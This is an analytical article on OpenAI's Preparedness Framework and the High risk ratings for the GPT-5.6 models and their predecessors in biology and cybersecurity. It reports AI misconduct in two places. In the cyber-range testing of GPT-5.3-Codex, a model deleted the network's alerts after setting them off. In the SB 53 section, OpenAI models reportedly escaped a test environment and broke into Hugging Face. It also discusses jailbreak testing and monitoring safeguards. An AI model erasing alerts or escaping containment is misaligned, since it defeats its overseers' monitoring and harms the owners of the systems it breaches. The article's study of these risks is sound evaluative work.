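# Rating every model in a family as high risk for cyber and biological misuse

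## What a High rating means under OpenAI's framework

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It treated all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the smaller and faster members of a model family had never received a High rating in any category.

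A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The "High" rating comes from a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides that a model could enable severe harm and what OpenAI must do before releasing it. The worry is that useful knowledge can often also be used for harm. A model that helps a virologist work out why an experiment failed can also help someone trying to grow a pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws for a software company can find them for a criminal. OpenAI tests its new models against thresholds in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The GPT-5.6 models stayed below High in self-improvement.

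### From four risk levels to two thresholds

OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to give every model two grades per category. Its staff would evaluate a version with no safety measures, including copies fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and then repeat the evaluations with safety measures in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after mitigation was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), though OpenAI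 described its estimates of the levels as "speculative".

OpenAI released version 2 of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025 and applied it to GPT-5.6. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work, and it redefined the remaining levels, High and Critical, as capability thresholds. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies but does not rate.

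OpenAI also dropped the second round of testing, calling it a "flawed approach" to re-run capability evaluations on a model with its safeguards on. It did not explain why, but a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about them. Its low score shows very little about what happens once a determined user finds wording that gets around the refusals. Under version 2, OpenAI must instead produce evidence on each safeguard.

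Fortune (2025) reported the change as a loosening, since OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps. That is accurate but incomplete, because the old limit applied to the grade after mitigation. The 2023 rules already allowed OpenAI to release a model graded high before mitigation if safeguards brought the grade down to medium or lower, and OpenAI noted even then that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough mitigation. The larger change is that, since 2025, release has depended on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk instead of on a score.

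### The definitions of High and Critical

Version 2 of the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has other policies for much smaller harms, such as a ransomware attack on one company or a single poisoning. A High rating therefore concerns a model's possible contribution to a catastrophe, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "high risk". A capability can become a Tracked Category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

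High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, makes the same distinction. The wording of each level differs by category.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes people with no training. OpenAI's example in 2023 was someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. Known threats are agents that already exist. Counterfactual assistance, which researchers usually call uplift, is the difference between what a novice could do with the model and what the same person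 could do without it, given unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

The fixed 2021 baseline matters a good deal for cheap models, because a model is not exempt for being weaker than its contemporaries or for adding nothing to what last year's flagship could do. The same threshold applies to Luna and Sol. If small models keep catching up with older large ones, they will probably cross it some time after the flagships do, without any change in the rules.

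A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the class OpenAI associates with high mortality and easy transmission. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the entire engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Under the 2023 version, a model was High if it could help an expert develop any novel threat, and Critical if it could help "anyone", trained or not, create a known threat. Version 2 has neither provision, and a model that could help people with no training create a known threat would now count as High.

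A model rates High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks, the scarce skills and hours of work that limit how many attacks an attacker can mount. It can do this either by automating cyber operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. OpenAI defines neither phrase. In ordinary security usage, a hardened system is one whose operators have patched the known flaws, switched off unneeded services and restricted who can log in. "Reasonably" presumably sets the bar at a competently run organisation, above a practice machine with a planted flaw and below the best-defended military network. An operationally relevant vulnerability would be one that a real attacker could use against software that people actually run. OpenAI is mostly concerned about volume, with familiar attacks becoming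 so easy to mount and so numerous that defenders cannot keep up.

A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which OpenAI first gave a model this rating, restates the zero-day criterion as what a model can do with the right tools and access. Requiring exploits in "many" critical systems sets a lower bar than the 2023 text, which asked for exploits across "all software projects", something hardly any conceivable system would manage.

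A model rates High for self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It rates Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

Hardly any of these definitions contains a number; the numbers come from the tests. The definitions depend mostly on the words "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably", so two careful people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had met them.

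### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. The framework also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

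The list covers small models under "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This presumably saves a lot of work, since a compressed copy will seldom outdo its original. OpenAI's text has no matching rule for small models derived from a High parent. They are presumed neither High nor safe, so somebody has to test them.

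Every covered model undergoes automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. These tests are proxies, because OpenAI cannot responsibly let a novice try to make a weapon with a chatbot. It instead tests models for the skills it thinks a novice would lack. The GPT-5.6 card names hands-on laboratory work and troubleshooting as a main bottleneck for biology. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance above which a model may have reached the capability level. For some of the biology tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

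OpenAI tries to measure what a capable adversary could get out of a model. It tests a variant that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The rating rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not on a formula applied to test scores. A test can count for less if models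 already score near the maximum or if its method is weak.

The framework leaves room for a precautionary rating, in which a developer treats a model as High because it cannot rule High out, even without proof that the model has crossed the threshold. The framework has no clause by that name, but it does require work on safeguards to begin once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used the word "precautionarily" for the biology rating of all three models and added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

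For a model above the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists how the deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each path to harm with safeguards and security controls, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. Many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, so OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones. Once a company has built protections for its flagship, extending the High rating to a cheaper model in the same family therefore takes less work.

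The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It weighs the model's level of capability, the potential harm, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk already posed by other companies' models. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for sufficiency. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions.

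The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees both and can require reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and they are available. The High rating and the finding that the safeguards are good enough therefore both come from the company that sells the model. By November 2026, OpenAI had begun to require a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

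### What each rating requires

The table lists OpenAI's requirements for each category. A "High standard" is the level of protection that the framework's appendices illustrate for High models. Misuse safeguards protect against malicious users, and misalignment safeguards protect against a model that causes harm on its own, against the wishes of its operators.

| Category | Misuse safeguards at High | Security controls at High | Misalignment safeguards at High | What Critical adds |
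|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High standard, before external deployment | High standard | None specific to the category | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | High standard, for external deployment | High standard | High standard, for large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
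| AI self-improvement | None specific to the category | High standard | None specific to the category | The same halt |

Cybersecurity has the extra requirement because OpenAI is concerned that a model skilled at breaking into systems, if it could also act autonomously for long periods, might get past the sandboxes and monitors the company relies on to track every other risk. This danger exists before any customer has access, so the requirement starts with wide use by OpenAI's own staff. A separate provision on long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories, lists a misalignment report as a possible response for a model that is High in any Tracked Category, so a blank cell in that column does not rule out such a report.

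Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue in three ways that its safeguards work. It can claim that the model is robust, meaning that it refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals). It can claim that its monitoring catches misuse before the harm grows too large, through automated detection, human review and bans. Or it can claim that the people with access are trustworthy, for example because it has verified their identities. For each plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI needs at least one of these claims, and one may be enough. The appendix suggests checking them with jailbreak bounties, measurements of how many bad requests the monitors catch, and counts of the accounts a red team can create unnoticed. OpenAI says the examples are illustrative and not a checklist.

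The text is more definite about security, listing practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models. These include limiting access to employees whose jobs need it, multi-factor authentication, encryption, separated networks, staff on call around the clock and regular third-party audits. The practices are largely meant to keep the weights from being stolen, because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitors and train away its refusals.

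OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published version 2 of the framework, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when its next model may have been at the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both labels were still in use in November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

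None of the requirements at High bans a model's release. The rating describes what the model can do with its safeguards off, which is why OpenAI tests a variant that rarely refuses requests. Whether the company may release the model depends on the risk that remains with the safeguards on. People who use Luna in ChatGPT get the version with safeguards, not the variant used in testing. The shared rating also doesn't mean that Luna is as capable as Sol, because High covers every capability level from its threshold up to Critical. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the three models' capability profiles differ, and it fitted the safeguards to each model separately.

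### When a rival releases without safeguards

A clause on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust the level of safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. Such a release already makes the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own precautions reduce the total danger by less. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

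Fortune described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical capability, but it only lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to a level still above the rival's. Critics object that such a clause can lower everyone's standards. The clause doesn't change the rating, because OpenAI measures a model's capability against the tools of 2021, whatever competitors have released since. Their releases matter only when OpenAI decides how much protection is enough. At that stage, the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary considerations also include the risk from other companies' deployments, as noted above, and OpenAI sets no requirement to acknowledge this publicly.

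### Models, systems and families

The thresholds in version 2 are written for "the model", the testing rules for a "deployment", and the safeguards for a "covered system". OpenAI uses the three terms rather loosely, but the framework has no provision for rating a family. A flagship's rating does not automatically apply to the cheaper models in its family, and small models are not exempt. The framework differs in this from laws that select models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company's practices fit such laws, notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

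A family-wide High rating summarizes separate findings for each model in each category. GPT-5.6 had six High findings, covering three models in two categories, and the evidence may be stronger for some than for others. Each finding also applies to a particular version of a model. When OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August 2026, it rated both High again in cybersecurity and biology, while the July versions remained in use in Codex, its coding tool.

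## How the High rating spread from one model to most releases, July 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI first applied version 2 of its framework in April 2025, to the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and found that neither reached High in any category. Both came close in biology. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), they could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

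The scores give some idea of how close o3 and o4-mini were to High in biology. One set of multiple-choice questions covers tacit laboratory knowledge, which people normally learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. Both models beat 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile PhD expert, but fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%. They were much further from High in cybersecurity. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges and o4-mini solved 41%. OpenAI also built two cyber ranges, imitation networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, and neither model completed either one unless testers supplied part of the code.

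### The first precautionary ratings, in biology

OpenAI gave its first High rating, for biology only, on 17 July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

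OpenAI argued that earlier models were already near the High threshold and that each new one improved a little. Any single gain might look minor, but together they could carry a model across the threshold. This worry is reasonable, because a reviewer who sees only a slight change since the last release has little reason to overturn the last verdict, and could keep confirming it long after it stopped being true.

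ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. It had OpenAI's highest score on a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI, found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks where finding and combining many sources helped. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions because they depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

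OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 and thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the model made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. That counts against a High rating, since the threshold concerns novices. But the framework's "novice" has some basic training, and the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

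Three weeks later, OpenAI also rated gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of GPT-5, High in biology, again without definitive evidence. This time its main reason, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), was "organizational readiness", since future updates might make the model more capable. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts. On the tacit-knowledge questions, o3 was still the best model OpenAI had tested.

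gpt-5-thinking received a higher rating than o3 for about the same measured ability in biology. OpenAI had changed how it treated models near the threshold, and from then on High in biology was more or less the default for its leading models. OpenAI simply noted that it was treating the coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex like its other recent models when it gave them the rating in November and February.

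### The mini and nano models of GPT-5

GPT-5 was already a family of models, which included gpt-5-thinking, a fast model for ordinary questions called gpt-5-main, mini versions of both, and an even smaller "nano" version of gpt-5-thinking for developers. When OpenAI announced the High rating for biology, it named only gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" setting, which uses more computing power on each answer. Elsewhere in the card, it described treating "this launch" as High, which leaves some doubt about whether the rating also covered the other models.

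OpenAI did not clearly rate gpt-5-thinking-mini as High, but it gave the model the same biological safeguards as a High model: training to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitors on all of its traffic, and bans for offending accounts. With training alone, the mini model's answers were safe 93.6% of the time on difficult prompts that biologists wrote to extract dangerous information, compared with 92.1% for the larger model. OpenAI's description of the monitors does not mention the nano version.

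In cybersecurity, OpenAI made a single finding that the whole GPT-5 series fell below High. Unexpectedly, the mini did better than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's cyber range, which OpenAI had expanded to five scenarios. gpt-5-thinking solved none of them without help in 30 attempts each, while the mini solved one of the easier ones twice. With hints, the mini was also the first OpenAI model to get through a harder scenario that imitates the network of an online shop. OpenAI thought the mini probably did better because gpt-5-thinking typically worked at shorter length.

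Neither result was close to High, but they show that a cheaper model can score higher than the flagship in its family. A developer that tested only gpt-5-thinking would have underestimated what GPT-5 could do on these networks.

### From biology to cybersecurity

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below High in cybersecurity in November 2025, but OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as if each new model could reach High, so the precaution now started before it had tested the model. It also reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. These scores can't be compared with o3's 59% because OpenAI had moved to a harder set of challenges in July.

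On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning in more detail than any of the biology ratings had. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark. Earlier models had missed at least one, and GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, had lacked consistency.

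GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, but the size of the improvement varied:

- On professional capture-the-flag challenges, it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, a public test of finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency.
- On the cyber range, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, against eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

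The range result was therefore the main evidence of a jump. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the score is a better measure of whether the model could solve a scenario at all than of how reliably it could. In one scenario, the model set off the network's alarms, then found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. The testers had left the key exposed by accident, and the model failed the scenario after they fixed the mistake.

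Some evidence also counted against a High rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its ranges do not yet represent a hardened target, with defenders who might notice an intruder and interrupt the attack. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI considered its three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It wrote that it could not be certain the model had the capability, only that it "cannot rule out" that it did. That seems fair, because the tests gave good evidence of skill but rather little about performance against "reasonably hardened targets", which one route to the High rating requires.

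The rating affected how people could use the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately open full access through its API, which lets customers build a model into their own software, because full access would have let them automate the model at scale. OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

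A month later, OpenAI extended the High cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, describes it as the first general-purpose model with protections for that level of capability. It solved nine of the 13 scenarios in a later version of the cyber range, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model before it. GPT-5.5, which was later also rated High, solved 12.

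### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's Instant models give quick answers with little reasoning. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of them that OpenAI treated as High, and the rating covered both biology and cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity for that reason. OpenAI did not repeat its earlier argument that it could not rule the capability out. Its cautious treatment of earlier models had become a precedent for rating new models with similar results.

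OpenAI ran the cyber tests at "xhigh" reasoning effort, which lets a model think for much longer, but users got GPT-5.5 Instant only at low effort. The rating therefore overstates what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen. Even at xhigh, the model handled long tasks poorly and did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI's name for the main GPT-5.5 model, though it solved ten of the 13 range scenarios.

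OpenAI gave less explanation for the biology rating. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the indicative threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. On the tacit-knowledge questions, it just passed the consensus score of 80%, but only if refusals counted as correct answers. OpenAI counts them that way so that refusals do not make a model look less capable than it is. The company did not call this rating precautionary, though the scores do not seem to prove that the model had crossed the High threshold.

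A better argument for applying the High safeguards is that GPT-5.5 Instant depended more on automated monitors than GPT-5.5 Thinking did, even though it was the weaker model. On OpenAI's hardest synthetic biology prompts, training alone prevented a violation in 48% of cases for Instant and 81% for Thinking. Adding the monitors raised these figures to 92% and 95%.

Because GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence, OpenAI considered it below High for self-improvement without testing it. OpenAI could not use the same reasoning for biology and cybersecurity, where GPT-5.5 Thinking was rated High, so it had to assess Instant separately.

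GPT-5.5 Instant seems to conflict with OpenAI's later claim, made about GPT-5.6, that the "smaller and faster" members of a family had never been High in any category before. It was faster than GPT-5.5 Thinking, carried the same version number, and was High in two categories.

OpenAI probably does not count Instant models as the small members of a family. It presented GPT-5.5 Instant as the latest in a separate line and compared it mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant. The fast model in the GPT-5 release, gpt-5-main, also had its own mini version, so OpenAI already distinguished fast models from small ones. On this reading, the claim means that GPT-5.6 was the first family whose cheaper tiers, such as mini and nano, OpenAI rated High. That fits o4-mini, which was below High in every category, and it fits gpt-5-thinking-mini if that model had High safeguards without the rating. OpenAI had already rated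 GPT-5.5 Instant High, although it was faster and weaker than the flagship.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so by the time OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity, breaking its own framework could also mean breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance.

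If OpenAI's published framework attaches certain safeguards to the High threshold, omitting them can violate the law, even though the law does not require OpenAI to have that threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called this requirement a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company that rates a model High because it is unsure takes on legal duties that it would have avoided with a lower rating.

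Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, for the "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety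 Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

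The framework's text favors the critics, because its cybersecurity requirement contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, which is to guard against a skilled attacker that can also act alone for a long time. But OpenAI's own tests make that position harder to defend, because it wrote that the model's cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also applied the High rating because it could not rule out High cyber capability, yet it left the safeguards off because autonomy had not been demonstrated, even though it could not measure autonomy definitively.

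The Midas Project's case also has a gap, because the requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, and releasing a model to customers does not by itself trigger it. Anyone enforcing the law would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex at the time and with what protections.

California's Attorney General could seek penalties that might reach millions of dollars, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. Nolan reported no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex.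 The same article calls the framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. OpenAI does choose what to put in the framework, but SB 53 requires the company to follow it once it is published.

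## How the three GPT-5.6 models were tested and rated, June and July 2026

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High before releasing any of them to the public. The ratings first appeared in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which accompanied a limited preview on 26 June, and did not change at general release on 9 July.

In the July card, OpenAI plotted most of its results as curves of a model's score against its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does on a problem. In the text beside the curves, OpenAI often names only the best-scoring model, usually Sol. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), fills some of the gaps with a table of separate scores for Terra and Luna in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

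### Four tests of laboratory knowledge

OpenAI used four sets of written questions to test the models for the practical laboratory knowledge that it thinks novices lack. It reported no separate tests for chemistry. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it uses the biology results to rate the whole biological and chemical category.

SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent, supplied 350 questions on virology troubleshooting that PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. With four statements, a random guess would succeed about one time in 16. SecureBio had tried its questions on 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%,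 which OpenAI rounded up to 31% and used as the indicative threshold. All three GPT-5.6 models passed it, and Sol scored highest with 55.5%.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, which OpenAI adapted from a multiple-choice set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question gives a commonly published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, and describes what went wrong as a result. The model has to explain the fix in its own words. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 54%. All three models scored below it. Sol came closest with 43.5%, about 11 questions short of the threshold and roughly level with the median expert's 42%. ChatGPT agent had not reached that median a year earlier.

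The tacit-knowledge test, which OpenAI had already used on o3, consists of 60 multiple-choice questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. They are unpublished, so they should not be in models' training data. The threshold is 80%, the experts' consensus score, calculated from their most common answer to each question.

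Terra did best on this test, with 84.1%, about two and a half questions above the threshold. But that figure counts every refusal, and every cautious answer that avoids part of the question, as correct. This adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. A model would not have got all of those questions right, so Terra's narrow pass is fairly weak evidence that it knows as much as the pooled experts. Still, the result means OpenAI could not use the test to rule out such knowledge.

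For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures. Each question introduced a realistic mistake, such as a poor mixing technique, and described the failure it caused. The 80th-percentile score among 12 other experts was 36.4%, and Sol scored 48.0%. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three, so a different group might have moved the threshold by several points. Sol's margin of nearly 12 points makes it less likely that this would have changed the result.

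### Why three passes led to a precautionary rating

The best GPT-5.6 scores were above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat all three models as High. It also acknowledged that two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the best attainable result that the test no longer separates them. The older GPT-5.5 had scored higher than any GPT-5.6 model on both the tacit-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI thought saturation or random noise might explain.

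Saturation is a plausible explanation for the tacit-knowledge test, where scores are in the eighties and each question is worth 1.7 points. It is a less plausible explanation for TroubleshootingBench, where Sol missed more than half the questions, unless many of them have ambiguous answers or faulty grading. Noise seems more likely there. A saturated test can still show that a model outscores experts, but it can't show which of two models is better.

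Without those two tests, OpenAI would have had one pass and one failure. GPT-5.6 passed the virology test by a wide margin, but OpenAI had previously rated o3 below High even though o3 far outscored human experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The four tests therefore do not prove that GPT-5.6 could help a novice make a weapon, and OpenAI did not claim that they did, but they leave too much doubt to rule it out.

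OpenAI may also use a majority of test results to decide ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new card for the August update of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, mentioned a "currently applicable majority rule" for the biology tests of Critical capability. If the same rule applies to High, three passes out of four would be enough to decide the rating. Such a rule doesn't fit well with the framework, which describes ratings as a holistic judgement, although a majority could be the starting point for one.

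In July, OpenAI gave a single count for the whole family, three passes out of four, and the winning scores it quoted came from two different models. In August, it counted Sol and Luna separately and found three passes for each. The August version of Luna had the higher tacit-knowledge score of the two, 82.97% with refusals counted as correct.

### Biology tests for the Critical level

The Critical level mostly concerns novel threats, and OpenAI believes that designing a new pathogen is an important bottleneck to making one. It used three biological design tests as stand-ins for designing a pathogen. None of them involves making anything dangerous, and OpenAI reported results only for Sol.

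One test concerns adeno-associated virus (AAV), which researchers use to deliver genes into cells. Some variants of its protein shell assemble properly around the virus's genetic material, while others don't. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that works on such shells, developed the test. The model receives 5,000 variants with their measured success rates and has to predict the rates of 1,000 more. It can write code, use a graphics processor and search the web. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A simple method using an openly available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.600 on the advice of experts, and Sol scored 0.529.

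Another test gives the model five very similar proteins that might attach to the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, gives all five a high score, but only one worked in the laboratory. OpenAI set the threshold at 30%, and Sol scored 7.6% with four attempts at each problem.

That score is surprisingly low. Someone who knew that exactly one protein worked and guessed at random would find it at least once in four tries 59% of the time. OpenAI did not tell the models how many worked, so they presumably lost credit for naming several or none. The result may reflect how OpenAI posed the problem as well as a lack of skill.

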